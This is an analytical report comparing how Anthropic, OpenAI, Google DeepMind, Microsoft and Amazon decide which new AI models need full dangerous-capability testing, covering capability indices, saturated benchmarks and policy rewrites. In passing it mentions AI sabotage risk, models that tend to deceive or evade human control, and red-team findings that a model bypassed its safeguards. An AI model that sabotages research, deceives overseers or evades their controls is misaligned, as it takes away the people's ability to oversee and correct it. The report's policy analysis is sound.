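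Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks. To estimate the error, staff recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on particular tests, but it can't correct for a full set of benchmarks that favors a model's strengths. Anthropic used the benchmarks its teams normally track and acknowledged that these are also a selection. Staff also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

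That check was needed because Ho and colleagues had found that a similar method often gives false alarms. In simulated data with steady progress, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. They recommended it only as a prompt for further investigation. False alarms matter less to Anthropic than missed accelerations, because the company uses the test mainly to rule acceleration out. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all the leading models had accelerated.

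Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview, but not that AI was the cause. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them much. It withheld the details of the research from the public but gave outside reviewers more information.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reports these scores:

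| Model | AECI |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 |

Staff calculated all three scores from the same 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches. With so few evaluations, the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. Other tests support the order, since Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability evaluations and remained weaker than Mythos Preview overall. The slope ratio did not change, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that set a new high.

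Anthropic kept the index in its system card for Claude Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Two months later, an outside estimate came close to a doubling. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Such an estimate concerns how research is done, whereas the slope of the index shows only its results.

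### What each measure needs and averages over

To calculate effective compute, a developer must fit a curve to the training compute and losses of models trained with one recipe at several scales. Companies rarely publish these figures, so outsiders can seldom check the result. The curve also goes out of date when the recipe changes. An index needs only benchmark scores, which outsiders can collect for models from many companies, and a computer can fit it in seconds. Anthropic loses part of this advantage by using mostly internal benchmarks, because the public cannot recalculate its scores. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic gave the model's scores on 212 benchmarks to METR, an outside group (METR, 2026).

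An index also reflects the gains after pretraining that effective compute leaves out. Reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning raise a model's score if they help it complete the benchmark tasks. Anthropic treats each setting of a model, such as a higher level of reasoning effort, as a separate entry and uses the highest-scoring one for the trend.

The drawback is that a score then depends on how well the testers used the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to make low-level code run faster. With the standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up, less than the 252-fold speed-up of the older Opus 4.5. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard one.

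Both measures average over many tasks. With effective compute, the developer chooses the weight of each dataset. In an index, the weights depend partly on the fit, which gives more influence to benchmarks that separate the models well, and partly on which benchmarks are in the collection. Ho and colleagues noted that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI tries to limit the resulting errors by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

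A model can have a low general score and still be very capable in one specialised field. Epoch AI therefore also calculates indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. From the results, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill.

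### When benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. An index delays the problem because new, harder tests can replace old ones on the same scale, but it still needs tests that the newest models sometimes fail. When Ho and colleagues published their scale in late 2025, the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, although they thought the fit had exaggerated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. By April 2026, most benchmarks in Anthropic's index were below Mythos Preview's level, which is one reason for that model's large error bars.

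Saturated tests make models look closer together than they are, which is dangerous when the comparison decides whether a new model needs full safety testing. If the reference model scores 97% on the main tests, a new model can gain at most three points, however much better it is. A developer that requires full testing only after a ten-point gain would then exempt every later model.

Loss has no such maximum score, but it also becomes less informative as models improve. In the worked example, the first fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.075, the second by 0.061 and the third by 0.050. The same error in measuring loss therefore causes a larger error in K each time.

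Anthropic's tests of AI research skills were largely saturated by the spring of 2026. The company had used them to rule out dangerous abilities, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. But Mythos Preview and the models just before it passed nearly all the thresholds, and Anthropic stated that the suite no longer provided evidence that a model lacked such abilities. It stopped reporting tasks with a maximum score because they did not distinguish between recent models. It kept tasks without one, which can still show which of two models is better even though they no longer show that either is safe. In one of these, speeding up the training of a language model, the average speed-up rose from 34 times for Opus 4.6 to 52 times for Mythos Preview.

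METR had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. The tasks were not enough to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, and METR would have had to develop more hard ones to do so. METR could say only that the results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this conclusion.

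Evaluators now rely more on a few demanding tasks and on information from the developer. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one test, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model within a fixed budget, and on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote that when Anthropic makes its own decisions about new models, it gathers a great deal of data and the numbers go up, but whether a model has crossed a threshold is in the end "a function of vibes". He added that most of the resulting decisions were good.

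## What does Anthropic's "significantly more capable" test do?

Anthropic's "significantly more capable" test determines whether the company must publish an analysis of a new model's risks before its next regular report. It replaced the "notably more capable" test in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Unlike the earlier test, it requires Anthropic to publish an analysis but not to run particular tests, and it has no numerical margin.

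### The rewrite of February 2026

In earlier versions of the policy, the comparison was the first step in a process that could end in a pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional form of that commitment. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separated the measures it planned to take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious ones that it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone.

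The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all the models it has released to the public, however small their gains. For each model, or group of similar models, it describes the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. In 2024, Stein-Perlman asked for an unconditional commitment to assess models comprehensively at least every six months. Risk Reports come close to this, but the new policy lets Anthropic choose which tests to run.

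The test now matters only for models released between Risk Reports. If Anthropic determines that such a model is significantly more capable, it must publish an analysis when it releases the model. Otherwise the policy requires no analysis until the next Risk Report, although in practice Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release. Without the test, the policy would allow a much stronger model to be on sale for months without any published account of its risks. Since July, a Risk Report has covered models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date would miss the report, and the next one could be about seven months away.

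Wrongly deciding that a model is not significantly more capable is therefore a less serious mistake than it used to be. Under the old rule, a dangerous model that Anthropic wrongly placed below the margin could miss its tests. Now the public may go without an analysis for some months, but staff may have tested the model thoroughly anyway.

Without a numerical margin, staff no longer have to convert every improvement into effective compute, a conversion that worked badly for gains after pretraining. They can count better tools or longer reasoning as readily as a larger training run. But outsiders have lost the only figure they could hold the company to. In 2025, a fourfold gain in effective compute required full testing regardless of Anthropic's judgment. Under the current rule, staff may judge a fourfold gain insignificant or a twofold gain significant.

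### The wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The newest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It differs from version 3.0 on several points that affect the comparison:

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for a public model | Models in the most recent Risk Report | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed in any of three areas |
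| What Anthropic must publish | How the new model changes the Risk Report's analysis | An analysis of the new model's own risks |
| Reference for an internal model | Anthropic's public models | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Risks that count for an internal model | Those behind any of the policy's capability thresholds | High-stakes misalignment and automated research and development (R&D) |

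The reference for public models changed in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. The three areas are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated R&D; cyberattacks are not included. High-stakes misalignment means an AI system with access to sensitive assets could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Automated R&D means AI could take over or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

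In its change log, Anthropic describes the whole revision as a refinement of its "approach to off-cycle updates". Part of the revision changed an ambiguous "any" to "all". In version 3.0, a model had to be significantly more capable than "any" of the models in the Risk Report, which could mean all of them or at least one. On the second reading, almost every release would qualify, because Risk Reports also cover old and small models.

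The other part made the test harder to trigger. A Risk Report appears at most a few times a year, so under version 3.0 the reference stayed fixed for months. Now a model joins the reference as soon as Anthropic publishes an analysis of it in a system card or any other public document. After each strong model is added, the next one has to be more capable to trigger the test.

The policy also joins the areas in its list with "or", so a model can serve as a reference even if Anthropic has analysed its risks in only one of them. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on whether a model might sabotage research, but nothing on its knowledge of biology. A later model of equal overall ability would not trigger the test, even though Anthropic had published no analysis of either model's biological risks. This gap has little effect while system cards cover all three areas, as recent ones do, but the policy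 does not require that coverage.

### The trigger for internal models

Anthropic also uses new models inside the company before it releases them, and some may never go on sale. For these models, the policy compares risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so they do not limit how long staff can use the model beforehand.

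Capability is a poor guide to the risks of internal use. Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks if one answers employees' questions and the other runs experiments unsupervised, with access to the code that trains its successor. Anthropic has promised that its Risk Reports will at least cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The drawback is that nobody can compare two models' risks without first assessing the new model's. Staff need to know what the new model has access to, how well they monitor it and whether it tends to deceive. The usual shortcut of running the same automated tests on both models does not work here.

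Anthropic has also changed which models it compares internal models with. Under version 3.0, it compared them with its public models, so an internal model riskier than any public one would count as new even if Anthropic had already analysed a similar internal model. Under version 3.1, from April, it compared them with models in an earlier Risk Report instead. In the change log for that version, Anthropic lists three other changes and describes the rest as minor edits for style or clarity.

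By version 3.4, the trigger also no longer covered chemical and biological weapons, so an internal model with much greater skill in biology would not require its own analysis unless it also raised one of the other two risks. One argument for leaving these weapons out is that the public cannot ask an internal model for help with them, but a government could steal a model that had not been released. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a determined, sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

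Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and its discussion of misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and a system it calls "Model 2". Once Anthropic has publicly analysed an internal model, it also compares new public releases with that model. A later release could then be far stronger than anything on sale and still not trigger the test. Outsiders could not check the comparison, because they would have no access to the internal model.

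### Whether small gains can add up

Small gains can add up in effective compute as they did in the Tern company's test scores. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then makes three releases, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before:

| Release | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Second | 1.6× | 2.6× |
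| Third | 1.6× | 4.1× |

No release in the series comes near a fourfold gain over its predecessor, and none would, however long the series continued. Under the rule in force from 2024 to early 2026, the third release still needed full testing, because only a comprehensive assessment could change which model new releases were compared with.

The current wording has a similar protection. Suppose Anthropic would regard a fourfold gain as significant. If it publishes no analysis of the first and second releases, they do not become part of the reference, so it has to compare the third release with the original model. It finds a gain of 4.1 times and must publish an analysis.

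Anthropic may also publish an analysis when it does not have to. If it does so for every release, the reference moves each time, so the gain is always 1.6 times and the test never triggers. Anthropic could reply that the reference moves only after it has published an analysis, which is all the test would have required.

That reply is sound if the voluntary analyses are thorough. But the policy describes the contents of a Risk Report in detail and covers analyses between reports only briefly, so a few paragraphs might be enough to move the reference. Anthropic could argue that the first release's gain of 1.6 times changes little, then make the same argument when comparing the second release with the first and the third with the second. Each step would look reasonable, but nobody would have examined the full gain of 4.1 times. Version 3.0 was stricter on this point because only a new Risk Report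 could move the reference. The next Risk Report is still a check because it must cover all three releases, although Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

Anthropic's releases since April do not show this kind of drift. When Anthropic has relied on earlier findings instead of full testing, those findings came from a stronger model. This is safer because a weaker model should not exceed a limit that a stronger one stayed within, although it still could if it is better at a particular dangerous task.

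### Claude Opus 4.8

Version 3.3 took effect two days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, and it changed which models Anthropic had to compare Opus 4.8 with. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic would have compared it with the models in the most recent Risk Report, from February. The comparison now included Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners and whose risks it had analysed in April.

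Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 to be more capable than Claude Opus 4.7 but less capable than Mythos Preview. AECI, its general capability index, ranked the three models in the same order. Opus 4.8 was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public, but it did not advance the company's "capability frontier". Under the new wording, Anthropic did not need to decide whether Opus 4.8 was significantly more capable than the models of February.

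Anthropic nevertheless ran tests and published an analysis of all three areas, partly because the model was being released more widely. With general access, a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments, two routes to harm that a restricted model did not have. A comparison of capabilities cannot detect risks added by wider access, and Anthropic assessed the two routes separately.

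In practice, the comparison still limited testing as the old screen had, although Anthropic had officially abolished that function. Because Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, without expert red-teaming or uplift trials. It also did not repeat its internal staff survey on AI research, and it carried over its conclusions about automated research from Mythos Preview. The fourfold margin no longer applied, and there was no other written limit on using the comparison this way.

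Most of the automated results supported the ranking:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, first long task | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Virology, second long task | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Designing RNA sequences, best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Predicting how well RNA sequences work, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| The same prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |

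On nine other evaluations of life science skills, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one, tied with it on one, and did slightly to moderately worse on seven.

Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the biological risk tests, and Anthropic had to explain why this did not matter. One was the prediction task in the table, in which a model learns from a small set of measurements and then ranks unseen RNA sequences. Anthropic argued that a scientist would develop only the most promising sequences, so it added a score for the top 5%, on which Opus 4.8 did much worse than Mythos Preview. The reasoning is sensible, but the first system card to report this score was the one in which Anthropic needed to explain the exception.

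The other test measured whether models could design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The automated grader recorded a success for Opus 4.8 with seven of ten pathogens and none for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the zero mainly to the grader wrongly penalising a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If this explanation is right, the results are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous and do not support the ranking either. Anthropic does not use this test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

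Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more dangerous than Mythos Preview in chemistry and biology. The evidence makes this likely, especially because Mythos Preview led fairly consistently. But the human trials behind the conclusion tested a different model, and only automated tests compared that model with Opus 4.8.

### The Fable and Mythos 5 series

Twelve days after releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic introduced a model that did advance its frontier. It offers this model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone, with additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights without some of those safeguards, and at first only vetted partners could use it.

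No earlier model was capable enough for its results to cover this one, so Anthropic assessed the new model directly against the thresholds. It brought back expert red-teaming and the human trials it had skipped for Opus 4.8. In one trial, five teams of three planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help. In another, seven chemists worked on a new chemical agent with the model, while three worked with only the internet.

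The clearest warning came from an exercise on a harmless problem, protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours. Two of the three non-experts' teams produced better plans than any of the experts' teams. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The exercise suggests that the model can replace much of the expertise needed for a task of this kind, but six teams are too few to show that it makes expertise unnecessary.

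Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore added new filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research.

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at autonomous work and cyberattacks. A developer looking only at those results might not have called the model "significantly" more capable, yet direct tests in biology led to new safeguards. In its summary, Anthropic used the phrase "advances our capability frontier", which could apply to any gain over its best model. If Anthropic runs human trials whenever a model meets this looser standard, it will test more models than if it required them to be "significantly" more capable.

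In July, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. As with Opus 4.8, a stronger model already existed, but this time the public could use it, so Anthropic had already had to consider the risks of general access to a model at that level.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again as two forms of one model. Anthropic called the model its most capable so far.

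Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), argued that it is fair to treat Mythos 5.1 as strictly more capable than Mythos 5 when deciding about dangerous abilities, even though it is not better in every respect. Some of the biology reviewers disagreed. If Mowshowitz is right, Mythos 5.1 automatically needs the safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic already applied to Mythos 5. A finding of danger carries over to a stronger model, and a finding of safety carries over to a weaker one, such as Opus 4.8, but not the other way round. If the reviewers are right, neither inference is reliable in biology, because the model that is stronger overall could be weaker there.

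The latest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and describes how the model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. Mowshowitz called Mythos 5.2 the world's most powerful model. The system card again covers biological threats and automated research, and presents alignment risk as a change from the previous assessment. Anthropic published the kind of analysis that the test can require, whether or not it regarded the gain as significant.

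## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon decide which models need full testing?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon have committed to test every new frontier model, meaning one of their most capable, for dangerous abilities. They compare models mainly to decide whether a later version needs testing again. Microsoft begins with general benchmarks and runs deeper tests only on models that show "frontier capabilities". Unlike Anthropic before February 2026, none of the four states how large a gain in capability requires full testing.

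A developer that promises to test every frontier model still has to compare models to decide which ones qualify. Google DeepMind counts a model as frontier if its general abilities are close to or above those of other Google models. OpenAI's rule gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models. As the best models improve, a new model may not qualify even though an equally capable one would have a year earlier.

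### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to a new or changed deployment if the system might plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a model and how well they work. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so what follows describes version 2, from April 2025. It gives four examples of what the rule covers:

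- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any agentic system that substantially raises the capability frontier, including significant agents that only staff use;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights;
- incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

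The last example implies that most updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) need no new assessment. According to a footnote, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model it has found to be below its "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

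This assumption is reasonable for distilled and compressed models, which are usually weaker than the original. It is less safe for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can make a model much better at particular tasks. OpenAI would also have to measure an update to notice an unexpected gain, and the framework names no tests for this. The word "unexpectedly" is also odd, because an update that OpenAI expected to be far more capable would not fit the example, although the general rule could still cover it.

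Since the summer of 2025, the footnote has applied to fewer models, because OpenAI has treated some of its leading models as "High" in biology. Under the general rule, when existing safeguards already address the risks at the "High" level, a successor to one of these models needs a new assessment only if it might reach a further threshold, such as "Critical", or a threshold in another field. Anthropic was in a similar position with Claude Opus 4.1, which kept its predecessor's safeguards.

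OpenAI relied on its earlier work on GPT-5 when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the two models as the next iteration of GPT-5 and refers readers to the GPT-5 system card for most of the safeguards. It also reports new results on how the models behave with users, including those who show signs of psychosis or mania, or who depend on ChatGPT emotionally.

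Even a model that the framework covers may not get the most demanding tests. OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff from across the company. If the model stays below those scores, the group can recommend that OpenAI take no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

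OpenAI says it uses this arrangement because it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. Advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before. It plans occasional deep dives to check that the automated tests are still reliable. But the framework does not discuss the tests in detail, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, so readers cannot judge how cautious the scores are.

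Version 2 also dropped the two lowest of OpenAI's four risk levels, "Low" and "Medium", because they had not affected its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepts that the levels may have had no function but argues that they helped people think about how capable different models were. Relying on a comparison with an earlier model is safe only when that model was well below the threshold, and OpenAI's ratings no longer distinguish a model far below "High" from one just below it.

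OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. It says the company may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The results help OpenAI decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. This is close to a comparative screen, but OpenAI says only that it may run these evaluations "from time to time".

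The same document requires OpenAI to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI can leave a report unchanged if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

### The release of GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, on 14 April 2025, the day before the date on version 2 of its framework. It did not publish a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

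GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4o at programming. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that it scored 21.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's own tests. Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards. OpenAI answered that GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o but was not a frontier model, so it did not need the same safety reporting. The company later gave paying ChatGPT users access to GPT-4.1 and made a smaller version free to everyone.

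Whether OpenAI was right depends on which models GPT-4.1 is compared with. It was clearly ahead of GPT-4o in programming, which matters because programming skill is useful in cyberattacks, one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks. But OpenAI's examples of frontier models were the reasoning models o1 and o3, and a model can be weaker than these overall yet better than some of the company's other models at a particular skill. The spokesperson did not say which models or domains OpenAI had compared.

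OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing the results, but the missing card left outsiders with no account of any tests or of any reasons for skipping them. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, but OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments".

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran its own tests after the release and found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the model before it to ignore its safeguards and permit deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. This is one company's result, and it concerns safeguards rather than capability. It still exposes a weakness in the reasoning behind the missing card, because a model that is no more capable than frontier models can be easier to misuse than the model it replaces, and comparing capabilities would not reveal this.

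### Google DeepMind

Of the four companies, Google DeepMind has the policy most like Anthropic's old one. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff carry out a "critical capability assessment" before they first release a new frontier model outside the company. An exception allows low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the model, they must assess it again if both of these conditions hold:

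1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google DeepMind believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Staff check the first condition by running a "material capability change assessment" when they finish a round of post-training. They look at the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. To check the second condition, they may run lighter versions of their tests for dangerous abilities.

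The comparison is with the last checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that had a critical capability assessment. Like Anthropic's 2025 rule, this guards against small capability gains adding up unnoticed.

Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new frontier model from a new run therefore gets a full assessment before its first general release, even if it is hardly better than the old one. A version that improves greatly through reinforcement learning on the same base is only compared with the earlier version to decide whether it needs a full assessment. This division made more sense when most progress came from pretraining. More progress now comes from later training, so Google DeepMind depends more on the comparison to detect it.

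*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes version 3.0, from September 2025, which required another risk assessment if a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. That version gave the possible effect on the earlier justification as the reason for the rule. Version 3.1 turned that reason into the second condition, which the model must also meet. Staff can now find that a new model version is materially better and still decide not to assess it in full.

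A good argument for the change is that a model can improve materially, for example at translation, without becoming more able to help someone build a weapon. The drawback is that staff must judge what a gain means for safety before they have done the assessment needed to find out. One of Google DeepMind's examples of a gain large enough to matter is a new version reaching a critical threshold that the previous version had not, but staff may be unable to tell whether this has happened without the full assessment. The lighter tests reduce this problem, but they are optional under the framework, which states that staff "may" use them.

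Google DeepMind makes the comparison less risky by adding a separate safety buffer. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, which are meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If progress is too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also move a threshold if a model sets off an alert but staff decide that the model is still far from the critical level. The buffer resembles Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023, but Google DeepMind has not published its size.

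Version 3.1 added a lower set of thresholds for significant but less severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that a model might evade human control. A later version of a model may need another assessment sooner, because a smaller gain in capability could take it past one of these thresholds.

The framework does not name the person or committee that decides whether a gain is material. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but describes this section as thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind says it may use the same comparison to decide whether models below the frontier need a full assessment, but it does not promise to.

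### Microsoft

Microsoft first checks whether a model is highly capable in general, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) calls a "leading indicator assessment". Staff run benchmarks for six abilities they regard as precursors of dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomous planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, it gets a "deeper capability assessment", which includes adversarial testing and a serious effort to elicit its full capabilities.

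Microsoft runs the benchmarks during and after pretraining, after post-training, and before release. It repeats them at least every six months to detect gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The screen applies to every model covered by frontier AI laws and to models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned, including other companies' models.

Microsoft counts fine-tuning as substantial if it uses more than a third as much compute as training the base model did. If the base model took 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, fine-tuning with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would trigger the screen because it uses 40% as much compute. When Microsoft does not know how much compute another company's model took, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the limit for fine-tuning at about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

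This rule is easy to apply, but it measures the effort put into a model instead of the resulting capability. A small amount of fine-tuning can bring large gains on some tasks, as it did for Toolformer, so a developer could improve a model greatly and stay well below Microsoft's limit. The six-monthly repeat would detect the improvement only if the model were in scope for another reason.

Microsoft tries to avoid saturated benchmarks by using only those on which the best models typically score below 70%. A benchmark must also measure an advanced ability rather than a commercial application such as predicting financial markets, and have enough questions to allow for random variation in the answers.

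However, the standard for "frontier capabilities" may rise as staff replace old benchmarks with harder ones, so a model that qualifies for deeper testing one year might not qualify the next, even with the same dangerous skills. Microsoft publishes no qualifying score, and its framework does not specify whether staff compare the model with Microsoft's own models or with the best in the world.

General benchmarks also measure dangerous abilities only indirectly, a limit Microsoft acknowledges. It considers them the most useful early warning available at present, but intends to replace them with more direct tests of dangerous abilities as those tests improve. Until then, the screen will work only as well as general ability predicts dangerous ability. Microsoft argues that the approach is proportionate because it builds and uses a wide range of models, many designed for speed or efficiency, and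 wants to reserve deep testing for those that warrant it.

Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment if the risks of a released model materially change, for example because customers can now fine-tune it. Executive officers, or people they appoint, make the final decision on release. The framework does not specify who decides whether benchmark results show frontier capabilities.

### Amazon

Amazon has the shortest rule of the four. It tests new frontier models during training and before release, and it tests a released model again before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". In a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Amazon writes "materially" instead of "meaningfully", but it gives no measure for either word.

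The rule depends on what an update could do, so staff have to forecast its effect before they test. This can be stricter than waiting for a measured gain, since an update that might bring a large improvement needs testing even if the improvement never appears. But it also lets staff skip the tests if they expect little improvement, and then they may not find out that they were wrong. Amazon's framework does not name anyone to decide whether an update is major. If a model crosses a threshold in testing, the results go to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

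Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite in full, but the results give some idea of how a comparison would have worked. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) sets the model's scores beside those of two earlier models, including Nova Premier, which already had a safety report.

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
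|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Long answers about biology protocols | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Cybersecurity challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Cybersecurity challenges, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |

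Nova 2.0 Lite did about as well as the earlier Nova Premier on most of the biology tests, so comparing the two would have given little reason for full testing. Comparing it with Nova 1.0 Pro would have shown a clear gain on the three more practical biology tests. A developer should not assume that a model needs less testing because it is lower in the product range, as Nova 2.0 Lite is.

Krishna and colleagues describe a 7.5% improvement in the cybersecurity results, meaning 7.5 percentage points. There were 40 challenges, so the number solved rose from three to six with guidance and from one to four without it. A company could accurately call the unguided result a small gain of three challenges or a fourfold increase. Most of the improvement came on easy challenges. Testers then tried the model on Hack The Box, a platform with realistic practice targets, and concluded that it was still below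 Amazon's threshold.

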